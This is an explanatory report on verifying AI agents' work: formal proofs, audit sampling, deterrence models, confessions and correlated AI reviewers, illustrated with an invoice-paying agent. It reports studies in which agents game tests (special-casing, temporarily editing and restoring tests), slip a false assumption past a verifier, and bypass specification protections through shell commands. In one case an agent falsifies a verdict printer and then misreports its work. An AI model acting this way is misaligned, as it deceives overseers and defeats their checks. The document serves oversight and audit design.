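Lean code did not guarantee that a paper's main result had been checked either. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, Xena found that the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it promised formal versions of "many of the proofs", but a reader could easily take "comes with Lean code" to mean that a computer had checked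 the main result.

### What Zero-Trust Formal Methods removed from trust

Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, applied the same approach to software. The work started with Verus, which checks whether a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Verus turns this check into many small logical queries and sends them to a solver, z3. If z3 gives a wrong answer, Verus can approve a faulty program. AI agents add another danger. Philipp cites an earlier system whose model learned to get past the verifier by inserting a false assumption, which lets it prove anything.

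Philipp had AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, write all the code and proofs. The agents modified z3 to produce certificates, built checkers for them, usually two for each format, and proved that the checkers accept only valid certificates. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, which were about 5,100 lines. Nobody reviewed the rest of the roughly 132,000 lines of proofs and checker code.

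The checkers certified all 3,726 queries from 20 programs in about the time Verus took. But 17 of the programs were small examples and the other three were the checkers themselves, so the result doesn't show how much of other people's software the method could handle.

Security engineers call everything whose failure could let a false claim through the trusted computing base. Philipp's changed like this:

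| No longer trusted | Still trusted |
|---|---|
| z3's answer to any certified query | The kernel of Isabelle, the proof assistant that holds the specifications |
| The last step in translating programs into queries | The earlier translation steps, and the compilers |
| The agents' reports and tests of their own work | Small programs that read the input and print the verdict |
| The certificates themselves | The specifications, and the tools that stop agents from changing them |

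The right-hand column matters because an agent can attack it. Philipp planted defects to see what would get through. The checkers rejected every false certificate, but the surrounding process had six gaps. For example, the system blocked agents from changing a protected specification with the editing tools, but not with an ordinary shell command. In an earlier trial, one agent with instructions to deceive the reviewers altered the function that prints the verdict so that it could print "verified" for a rejected proof. The agent wrote in its final report that it had created nothing. Philipp closed the gaps, but the protective tools still run under the agents' own user account, so a determined agent could disable them.

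### A valid proof of the wrong statement

When a program checks the work, the specification becomes the weak point, because the program can check a proof against a formal statement but not whether that statement means what people intended.

*Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a set of lecture notes, gives a simple example. The claim is that every prime greater than 2 is odd. A faulty formal version is "if p is prime and p equals 4, then p is odd." No prime equals 4, so the statement covers no numbers and is trivially true. Lean accepts the proof, and an agent could truthfully report that its theorem, named "primes_are_odd", had passed.

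Other mistakes are easier to notice. Xena describes a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that mistakenly includes zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false and nobody can prove it. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are the dangerous ones, because they make the proof easier.

A program can also misread the question. Sundance, a new solver that Philipp tested, ignored commands that withdraw a condition. Given "x = 1", then a command withdrawing it, then "x = 2", it reported a contradiction and supplied a valid proof that x cannot be both 1 and 2. Philipp's basic checker accepted the proof. A checker can catch this error by reading the original question itself and confirming that the proof answers it.

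People may also misjudge which argument a computer has checked. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and found that the two did not correspond. The written argument could therefore be wrong even if the Lean proof is correct. Similarly, a successful check of an invoice wouldn't show that the agent's one-line reason for paying it was true.

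The invoice company might specify that it will pay an invoice if a delivery note exists for the order and covers the quantity billed. A supplier that bills twice for one delivery would then be paid twice. To prevent this, someone has to anticipate double billing and write the rule so that it compares the delivery with everything already paid against it.

The best protection is for someone other than the author to write the specification before the work starts, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis. Sometimes a program can generate it. *lf-lean* describes a tool for translating code from one proof language to another. The tool uses the original code to generate a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy. Most jobs have no original from which to derive a specification. Specifications can also grow too long to review with confidence. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification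 of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the crucial ones carefully.

### Ranking other work by how checkable it is

Most office work has no formal proof, but some of it comes close. The table runs from the most checkable work to the least.

| Work | How to check it | What can still get through |
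|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program checks every step | A statement that means something else |
| Three-way invoice match | A program compares order, delivery note and invoice | Goods the warehouse signed for without counting |
| Software with tests | A program runs the code on chosen inputs | Faults on inputs that nobody chose |
| Reproducible data analysis | Someone reruns the code on the same data | A convenient choice of data or method |
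| Forecasts | Someone scores them after the event | Anything, until then |
| Open-ended advice | An expert reads it | Options that the adviser left out |

A three-way match compares the company's order, the delivery note for what arrived, and the supplier's invoice. Instead of a one-line reason, the agent could submit the numbers of the matching order and delivery note. A simple program would look up both in records the agent cannot edit, and pay only if the figures agree. The agent still does the hard part of finding the right records for a messy invoice. If the warehouse has scanned the deliveries for 8,500 of the 10,000 invoices, staff need to examine only the other 1,500. At five minutes each, that takes 125 hours a month instead of 833. An invoice for legal advice would rank much lower, since nothing arrives at the warehouse.

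Software tests take little effort to run, but they are weak evidence if the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests. Philipp's reviewers introduced 18 deliberate errors into a program that reads queries, and the agents' own tests missed 15. Catching all the errors took 101 new tests.

Rerunning an analysis exposes invented figures and bad arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether the agent tried 20 methods and reported the most pleasing result. To prevent that, the company should choose the data and method before the agent sees the numbers.

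Forecasts need a scoring rule that rewards honesty. The Brier score is a penalty of (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a supplier has a 70% chance of delivering on time. An agent that reports 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it reports 90% to please the manager, the expected penalty rises to 0.25. But a few forecasts aren't enough to distinguish honest agents from lucky ones, and the scores may come too late to inform the decision.

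### When no cheap check exists

Suppose the company asks the agent whether to replace its main supplier. No program can check the answer, and the company will never see what would have happened if it had chosen differently. But much of the case for replacement consists of smaller claims that staff can check. They can compare current prices with the contract, count late deliveries in the warehouse's records, get quotes directly from rival suppliers and recalculate the saving. A manager must still judge, say, whether a cheaper supplier will stay reliable, but can do so without relying on the agent for the facts.

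Breaking up a task creates new ways to miss errors, because every part can pass its check while the whole is wrong. In Philipp's project, a reviewer found that two programs read the same specially crafted symbol differently. A false query could therefore pass both the check on its translation and the check on its answer. The agents' own tests had reported full success. In the supplier example, the price comparison might cover one year and the delivery record another, so someone has to check that the parts fit together.

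An agent can also mislead by leaving things out. A report that compares two suppliers and omits a cheaper third may still have every figure correct. The company can require an entry for every supplier on its approved list, with a reason for each exclusion, and have a program confirm that no supplier is missing. This doesn't help with suppliers the company has never heard of.

The company can limit how much depends on work it can't check. It might try the new supplier with one small order before moving the whole contract, or have an employee make the recommendation without the agent. Either choice gives up some of the speed that made the agent attractive. The company also shouldn't limit itself to questions whose answers are easy to check, since the decision to keep its main supplier may matter more than any single invoice.

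## Deciding how often to inspect and what follows when a lie is found

Checking an invoice takes staff five minutes, so they can examine only some of the agent's 10,000 reports a month. The company has to decide how many to inspect, which ones, and what to do when it finds a false report.

Inspections may discourage lies, and they also find some of the lies that happen anyway. These two purposes require different calculations of how often to inspect. The evidence that inspections discourage lying is much better for people than for AI systems.

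### The inspection game

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to AI systems. It assumes only that training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, not that a model consciously calculates.

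Suppose staff inspect a share *a* of the agent's reports, and an inspection catches a false report with probability *d*. An undetected lie gains the agent *g*, and a detected lie costs it *L*. The expected value of a lie is then

(1 − a·d) × g − a·d × L

Lying doesn't pay when this is negative, which happens when

a·d > g / (g + L)

If the loss from being caught is nine times the gain from a lie (L = 9g), the right-hand side is 1/10. With a catch rate of 60%, staff must inspect more than one invoice in six, or about 1,670 a month, which takes 139 hours. With a catch rate of 20%, they must inspect more than half. If the catch rate is below 10%, the AI system gains on average by lying even when staff inspect every invoice.

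A heavier penalty looks like a cheap alternative. If L is 99g, the threshold falls to 1/100, and 170 inspections a month are enough. But inspectors respond to incentives too. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues analyse, the auditor earns a reward for each lie it catches and pays a cost for each audit and each false alarm. Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour when

share of honest answers = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false alarm cost)

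The penalty for lying doesn't appear in this formula. If the auditor's reward for catching a lie is 10, an audit costs 1 and false alarms cost nothing, 90% of answers are honest however heavy the penalty is. A heavier penalty only reduces how often the auditor audits. When lies become rare, audits seldom find anything, so the auditor cuts back and lying becomes worthwhile again. Agarwal and colleagues add that the two sides won't necessarily settle at these rates of honesty and auditing.

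The company can avoid the problem by fixing the inspection rate in advance and not paying inspectors for each lie they find. Game theorists who studied arms control in the 1960s, including Michael Maschler, found that an inspector can do better by publicly committing to a rate than by deciding case by case.

### Announcing the rate and hiding the selection

The company can tell everyone that it inspects one invoice in six, but it shouldn't reveal which ones. If staff always check every sixth invoice, the inspection rate for the other five is zero. An agent whose training rewards whatever passes can learn that some invoices are safe to lie about, even if it never plans to exploit the pattern.

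The choice has to stay hidden until the agent has acted, as Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) argue in detail in *Blindfold*. The invoice company could draw its sample after the agent submits a payment and before the money leaves the account. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* makes a related theoretical case for hiding whether a task is real or a test. A misaligned system might then reveal itself in a test, or behave well on real work because it could be a test.

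### How many invoices to check

Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 reports are false and that an inspection never misses one. If staff check a random share *f* of the invoices, each false report escapes with probability 1 − f. The chance of finding at least one is therefore about

1 − (1 − f)²⁰

If staff check 150 invoices, f is 0.015 and they have a 26% chance of finding at least one false report. To raise that chance to 95%, they must check about 1,400. Real inspections miss some false reports, so f in the formula becomes f × d, where d is the catch rate. If d is 60%, the chance from checking 150 invoices falls to 17%.

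| Inspections needed each month | Catch rate 100% | Catch rate 60% | Catch rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a 95% chance of finding at least one of 20 false reports | 1,400 | 2,300 | 7,000 |
| To make lying unprofitable if L = 9g | 1,000 | 1,670 | 5,000 |

The similar numbers in the two rows are a coincidence. If the company had 100,000 invoices and the same share were false, about 1,500 perfect inspections would still give a 95% chance of finding a false one. Making lying unprofitable would take 10,000 inspections, because deterrence depends on the share of invoices inspected.

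A small sample with no lies in it is weak evidence that lying is rare, though managers often take it as good news. If 150 inspections that never miss a lie find none, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 2%, so as many as 200 of its 10,000 monthly reports could still be false. As a rule of thumb, a clean sample of *n* reports puts the upper limit at roughly 3/*n*.

### Random and risk-weighted samples

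Staff usually have some idea where the false reports are. Suppose they suspect the 1,000 invoices that come from new suppliers, and have time for 500 perfect inspections. The table gives the chance of finding at least one false report if their suspicion is right and if it is wrong.

| How staff use 500 inspections | 12 of 20 false reports involve new suppliers | None do |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 64% | 64% |
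| All on new suppliers | Almost 100% | 0% |
| 400 on new suppliers, 100 on the rest | Almost 100% | 20% |

Risk-weighted sampling finds more false reports when the company has guessed well which group is risky, but a company that inspects only that group will never learn that it guessed badly. The mixed plan gives up little and keeps some chance of finding false reports where the company didn't expect them. It also makes the total harder to estimate. Five false reports among the 400 inspected from new suppliers suggest about 12 or 13 in that group, while finding none in a sample of 100 from the other 9,000 means there could still be as many as 270 there.

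The risk score must not depend on anything the agent writes. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models chose between truthful and untruthful reports. The models mostly suppressed information when the odds of an audit depended on the report and they could see the payoffs, but mostly chose the truth when the odds didn't depend on the report. In a simulation of 600 cases, a minimum audit rate of 10%, applied regardless of the report, made truth the best choice 98% of the time. If the invoice company inspected mainly the invoices that the agent called "unusual", the agent would similarly have a reason to call fewer of them unusual.

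### What audits did in Indonesia and Denmark

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) tested the effect of audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Each village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken told 283 of them, chosen at random, that an audit was certain. To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate the materials used, and surveyed local prices and wages. They then compared each road's estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent.

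On average, 24% of the spending was missing. Making audits certain reduced that by about eight percentage points, which *Monitoring Corruption*, the working paper, judged more than enough to make the audits cost-effective. But almost 20% was still missing in the villages that knew auditors were coming. The inspection rate there was 100%, so the formula's other terms must explain the remaining losses. The auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom found proof of theft, so the catch rate was probably low. Prosecutions were rare, and the main penalty was embarrassment when auditors read out their findings at a village meeting. Project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives once they expected an audit, which suggests that some switched from diverting money to favouring family.

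*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately did not audit the rest. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

*Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, a 2010 working paper by Kleven and colleagues, found that people reported more of their own income after an audit, and that letters threatening an audit had more effect when they stated a higher chance of one. But the largest difference was between types of income. The abstract puts evasion at 0.3% on income that a third party, such as an employer, also reports to the tax office, and at 37% on income that only the taxpayer reports. Total evasion is low because 95% of income is in the first group. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment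 in Denmark* (2010) attributes this more to the reporting system than to any moral reluctance to cheat.

The experiment didn't randomly assign third-party reporting, so people with self-reported income may differ in other ways, but a gap of more than a hundredfold is hard to explain by differences in character alone.

At the invoice company, the warehouse scanner plays the employer's role. Once a program compares payments with the scanner's 8,500 recorded deliveries, false matches can remain undetected only among the other 1,500 invoices. If all 20 false matches are in that group, about 210 perfect inspections give a 95% chance of finding at least one, compared with 1,400 inspections without the scanner records. Buying another scanner may therefore be a better use of money than hiring another inspector.

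### What counts as a loss to an AI system

A village official can lose face and a taxpayer can lose money, but it's much less clear what an invoice agent can lose. The nearest counterpart is reward during training, and the invoice company doesn't train its agent. If staff catch the agent lying in March, it usually won't behave differently in April unless somebody retrains it or changes its instructions. A contract that makes the developer pay for false reports may be more useful, because the developer can respond to the loss.

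Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested penalties during training. They trained a small model to earn high scores from a scoring program that couldn't verify facts. Without audits, models trained this way invented details about nonexistent things in at least 97% of tests. They then audited randomly chosen answers with better scoring programs, and deducted a penalty when the original scorer had greatly overrated an answer.

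They kept the inspection rate times the fine constant, which on Becker's theory should deter equally. AI judges then compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before this training:

| Answers audited | Size of fine | Judges preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. Criminologists report a similar pattern in people, but the cause here may be different. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to a rare, enormous penalty dominating a training step. They also measured the quality of answers rather than lying itself, and their models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, very small by current standards.

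The same study compared random audits with audits triggered by a fixed threshold. Each audit did about as much good either way. The model also produced slightly more answers just below the threshold, which could mean it was learning to avoid audits, but the difference was within the margin of error.

### What happens when agents hear about inspections

A company that can't retrain its agent can still put a warning in the agent's instructions. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave coding agents tasks that no honest solution could complete, because one test contradicted the specification. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 such tasks. One extra sentence in its instructions changed that:

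| Sentence added | Tasks with cheating, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 |

The most effective sentence doesn't mention inspection, so the warnings may work largely by reminding the model of the rule. Ghosh also found that the agent didn't move its cheating to an extra tool that its instructions falsely described as unrecorded, which supports the same explanation.

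Other models respond less to warnings. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, told agents on similar tasks that a human auditor would review every file change. The overall effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In an unplanned breakdown by model, the notice cut cheating by GPT-5.6 from 97% to 75% of runs and by Kimi K3 from 95% to 43%. DeepSeek and Qwen barely changed, and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time. Ozer and Nti then told the agents that the specification took priority over the test and that reporting a conflict between the two was acceptable. None of the seven models cheated in the 280 runs that followed, which supports accepting "could not verify" as a proper answer.

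Telling a model the penalty for breaking a rule can make it break the rule more often. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models on choosing a supplier of toner cartridges. A regulation required a certified supplier, and the cheapest one cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. With no mention of a fine, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed every time. When its instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it obeyed 34% of the time. When they said an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, it again obeyed every time. Five of the twelve models obeyed every time with or without mention of the $2,400 fine.

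Some models, then, seem to treat a small fine as a fee for breaking the rule. In this experiment, the company would pay the fine, so Gemini may have been trying to save its employer money. Okamoto and colleagues also raised the odds and the fine together, so it is impossible to tell which one mattered. In 96% of the violations, the model openly mentioned the regulation it was about to break, which makes the experiment better evidence about obedience than about deception.

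Deterrence works only partly on AI systems, and its effect varies by model. The invoice company should state its rules plainly, mention that it inspects, and leave out any small penalty, all of which takes almost no effort. But it can't use the formula a·d > g/(g + L) to set the inspection rate for a deployed agent, because nobody knows the agent's g and L. Instead, it should inspect often enough to detect false reports if they reach a number it isn't willing to tolerate.

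### One catch and every copy of the model

Suppose managers think there is a 90% chance that their agent makes one false report in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it makes 20 in 10,000. They inspect 150 invoices without error and find a false one. The chance of finding at least one is 1.5% in the better case and 26% in the worse one, so the probability of the worse case rises from 10% to about two-thirds.

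Copies of an AI model share the same trained parameters, so one copy's false report is evidence about every copy, while a clerk's would be evidence mainly about that clerk. If the company runs five copies to share the work, it shouldn't replace the one it caught with another and carry on. Other companies that use the model for invoices would also benefit from hearing about the false report.

The evidence weakens as the work becomes less similar. *CheatBench* (2026) reports overall cheating rates from 11.2% to 77.9% across nine agents, and agents that rarely cheated in one category could cheat often in another. Even small differences in the setup may matter. In Ghosh's runs with a single false test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 39 of 90, but it cheated in none of the 120 runs by Ozer and Nti, whose instructions told agents to follow the specification. If the invoice company uses the same model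 to check expense claims, it should inspect more of those claims but needn't assume that they contain the same lies.

### What to do when an inspection finds a lie

Staff should preserve the evidence before they question the agent, restart it or correct the invoice. They should copy the agent's instructions, its model version, the documents it opened and every action it took, not just the final result. In three of Ghosh's runs, the agent edited a test to make it pass, ran it, and then restored the original, so only the record of its actions revealed the edit.

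The company should then suspend every copy of the agent's authority to make the kind of decision it lied about. Invoices will keep arriving, so this is practical only if the company has planned for it. A simple program could keep paying invoices whose deliveries have been scanned while staff handle the rest. Without a plan, managers will be under pressure to switch the agent back on before anyone understands what happened.

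The company should then review past work, starting with payments it can still recover. One lie often gives it a pattern to search for. If the agent cited a delivery note it never opened, a program can look for the same mismatch in every report since the current model version arrived. In a similar search, Ghosh ran a newer set of checks over old records and found a temporary test edit that the original analysis had missed. But a search for a known pattern won't find other kinds of lies. Ghosh's fixed rules caught 27 of 55 cheats, while a language model reading the same records caught all 55. The company should therefore also check a fresh random sample of old invoices.

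All this can follow from a false accusation. Suppose a check catches 60% of false reports and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and the company applies it to all 10,000 reports. It will flag 12 of the 20 false reports and about 100 honest ones, so nearly nine out of ten flags will be wrong. The language model in Ghosh's study flagged five of 202 honest runs, or 2.5%. Three of those flags came from a task that contradicted itself. One of Ghosh's early fixed rules was triggered by a variable called "nc", which is also the name of a networking program.

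An accurate record of actions can also mislead. In Ghosh's pilot study, nine runs were labeled as falsely reported successes based only on the agent's actions, even though the agent had reported changing the test in all nine. Investigators should therefore read what the agent told its user before calling the agent deceptive.

How strong the evidence must be depends on what the company plans to do. One flag is enough to hold a payment for a few days. Before the company accuses a supplier of fraud or blames a warehouse clerk for a missing note, someone who didn't raise the flag should examine the original documents and hear the supplier's or clerk's account. If the flag was wrong, the agent can get its authority back. If it was right, the agent should go back to proposing payments for staff to make until someone has fixed the cause and a new sample shows no problems.

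### Confessions and leniency

Investigations take less work when the wrongdoer confesses. Competition authorities in the United States and the European Union encourage confessions from members of cartels, groups of companies that secretly fix prices. The first member to report the cartel can escape punishment while the others face heavy fines, so each has a reason to confess before another does. But the scheme depends on members fearing detection, since those who feel safe have little to gain from confessing.

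OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a form of this approach for AI systems. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its main answer with a second output, listing the instructions it should have followed and admitting where it failed to follow them. A separate scoring program rewarded this confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affected the reward for the main answer.

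The model therefore gets a better deal than the cartel member. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare confessions to a tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward and keep what it gained by cheating. They expect models to learn to confess honestly because honesty is easier than lying convincingly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task and a 50% chance of fooling the scorer with a cheat, so cheating has the higher expected reward. If a false denial also has a 50% chance of fooling the scorer, but an honest confession backed by evidence convinces it 90% of the time, the model can expect more reward for confessing than for denying.

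In one test, OpenAI trained a model using a scorer that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the scorer by writing "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. Its confessions became more accurate during the same training, even though the same weak scorer judged them.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. That appears to be a share of all answers, so we can't tell from it what share of violations went unconfessed. If the model broke instructions in 22% of cases, for example, it failed to confess one violation in five. OpenAI says most failures came from genuine confusion, and it calls the work a proof of concept. In a later round of training, Barak and colleagues found that confessions seemed to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, although most of those failures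 were borderline.

*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a critical comment on the confession method, questions whether it will work for much more capable systems. A scorer can easily check a confession that points to a fault. If the system claims that nothing is wrong, the scorer has to check the whole answer, which was the original problem.

Sometimes asking is enough to reveal cheating. When Ghosh asked three Claude models for a final report that included anything the user should know, they disclosed all 55 of their cheats. Before that, two of the three had mentioned none of their 52 cheats. The agents tested by Ozer and Nti also wrote reports, but only 30% of the reports on cheating runs clearly explained the conflict, and Gemini's never did.

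After each batch, the invoice company could ask its agent to list any payments for which it hadn't opened the delivery note. Staff should hold those payments so that the agent gains nothing by lying, but they shouldn't treat each admission as a reason to suspend the agent. If the developer later trains the agent to avoid suspensions, the agent may learn to stop admitting things. When the agent admits something, staff know which invoice to check, and the check takes five minutes. They have no such lead when it stays silent, so they should keep the unlisted payments in the random sample at the usual rate.

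## Making second checks fail independently

A second reviewer can catch some of the false reports that the first misses, but the two usually miss some of the same ones for the same reasons. If their misses were independent, two reviewers who each miss one false report in ten would both miss only one in a hundred. But some false reports are hard for anyone to spot, and two AI reviewers may run on the same model or read the same forged document. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two checks miss the same fault for the same reason.

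### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose each reviewer misses a share *p* of false reports, and their misses have a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho). A correlation of 0 means the misses are unrelated, and 1 means both reviewers miss exactly the same reports. Then

share missed by both = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If each reviewer misses 10% of false reports (p = 0.10) and their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), together they miss 1%. With ρ = 0.44, they miss 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09, or about 5%. The second reviewer still catches nine in ten false reports overall, but only about half of those the first missed.

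For a panel of *n* reviewers, statisticians calculate how many independent reviewers would give equally precise results on average:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Nine reviewers whose errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.44 are equivalent to about two independent reviewers. Hiring more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.3 here.

### Separately written programs with the same mistakes

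In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the outputs. The Airbus A310 already used two programs to control its slats and flaps. The method depended on separate teams making unrelated mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they did.

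Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests on all 27 versions and compared the results with those of a reference program.

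Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and some programs from different universities failed on the same tests. For example, more than one student forgot one of the two angles that three points can form when they lie on a straight line.

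In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs drew a circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the agent or the language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages that the researchers could compare, 81 failed on exactly the same tests.

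Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Much of the gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of the failures. The worst trios failed 419 times, because two of their three programs were wrong together. The original experiment had led to a similarly limited conclusion, that voting may work but is less reliable than the assumption of independence implies.

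### How many votes a panel of AI judges is worth

Developers often use language models to grade other models' work, and some combine models from several companies in the hope that their errors will cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that 100 people chose most often counted as correct.

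The average correlation between the nine models' errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. With independent errors, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

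Choosing models from different families did little to fix this. Errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.9. Asking the models to reason step by step also lowered it to 1.9.

People disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the panel's "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges on a separate task with fixed answers.

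Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses. Their main panel had ten judges, made by using five small open-weight models with two prompt styles each. The ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would. The table gives results for several other panels on the same 400 pairs of responses.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority correct |
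|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six leading models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Leading and open-weight models together | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from three competing companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Mixing leading models with weaker ones helped more than choosing models from different companies, because the two groups' errors had a correlation of only 0.07. But the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models, so a higher effective number of independent judges does not always mean better decisions.

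A low correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues altered part of an answer key so that a group of judges with the same bias would be wrong together. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent, but its strong-majority decisions became less accurate.

None of these experiments tested reviewers on false reports about invoices, where their errors could be more or less correlated. The company can't estimate that correlation from how often its reviewers agree, because two reviewers also agree when both are wrong. It needs to test them on reports it already knows are false.

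### A model of common causes

Reliability engineers have long used a simple model of common-cause failure, which Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply to AI agents and the AI systems that audit them. With probability γ (gamma), something that the reviewers share causes all of them to miss a fault. Otherwise, each misses it independently with probability *q*. The chance that *k* reviewers all miss it is then

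γ + (1 − γ) × qᵏ

Adding reviewers shrinks the second term but doesn't affect γ. Ghanem and Al-Bander take a correlation of 0.44 from the finding that nine judges were worth about two independent ones. At that correlation, if each reviewer misses 10% of faults, γ is about 4.6%. Two such reviewers together miss about 5% of faults, and a hundred still miss 4.6%. Two reviewers whose misses were independent would together miss only 1%.

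The 4.6% is the highest floor these figures allow. The same figures also fit a model in which some faults are harder to find than others but none is impossible for reviewers to find. Under that model, nine reviewers would together miss about 0.9%. The correlation between pairs of reviewers can't show which model is right, so someone would have to test panels of three or more on the same faults.

### Grading an audit by its weakest part

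Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three axes: who controls the auditor, which components the auditor shares with the system it checks, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence undetected. On shared components, an auditor running on the same model with the same tools gets 0. A different version of the model gets 1, and another vendor's model and tools get 2. A grade of 3 requires models from several vendors or an ordinary program for the important checks, with a separate source of data. If a vendor won't disclose which model it uses, the grade can't exceed 1, because two products with different names may run on the same model.

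The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone seeking an undeserved pass needs to defeat the audit in only one way. An audit gets 0 if the auditor uses the company's own model and relies on the agent's account of its work, even if a regulator appointed the auditor.

Their example is a procurement agent that, much like the invoice agent, compares orders, invoices and delivery records. They calculate the chance that an audit finds and reports each of four kinds of fault that the agent missed: an instruction hidden in a supplier's note that suppresses a warning, a duplicate invoice with a changed payee, a log that an operator has rewritten, and covert coordination between the agent and its auditor. The grades are listed in the order control, components, evidence.

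| Audit | Grades | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Covert coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports on itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 6% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| External firm, same model family, logs that reveal changes | 2, 0, 2 | 9% | 9% | 90% | 9% |
| Internal team, separate components, hardware-signed records | 1, 3, 3 | 52% | 60% | 60% | 52% |
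| External firm, separate components, hardware-signed records | 2, 3, 3 | 77% | 90% | 90% | 77% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these percentages from assumed values, not measurements. To get the 6%, they assume that 90% of the misses of an auditor from the same model family have a common cause, so the auditor catches only about 10% of what the agent missed. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches. Other plausible values would give results from 2% to 16%. The internal team's zeros follow from the assumption that ordinary logs contain no usable trace of those two faults. The model also leaves out false alarms and any checks that human auditors make themselves.

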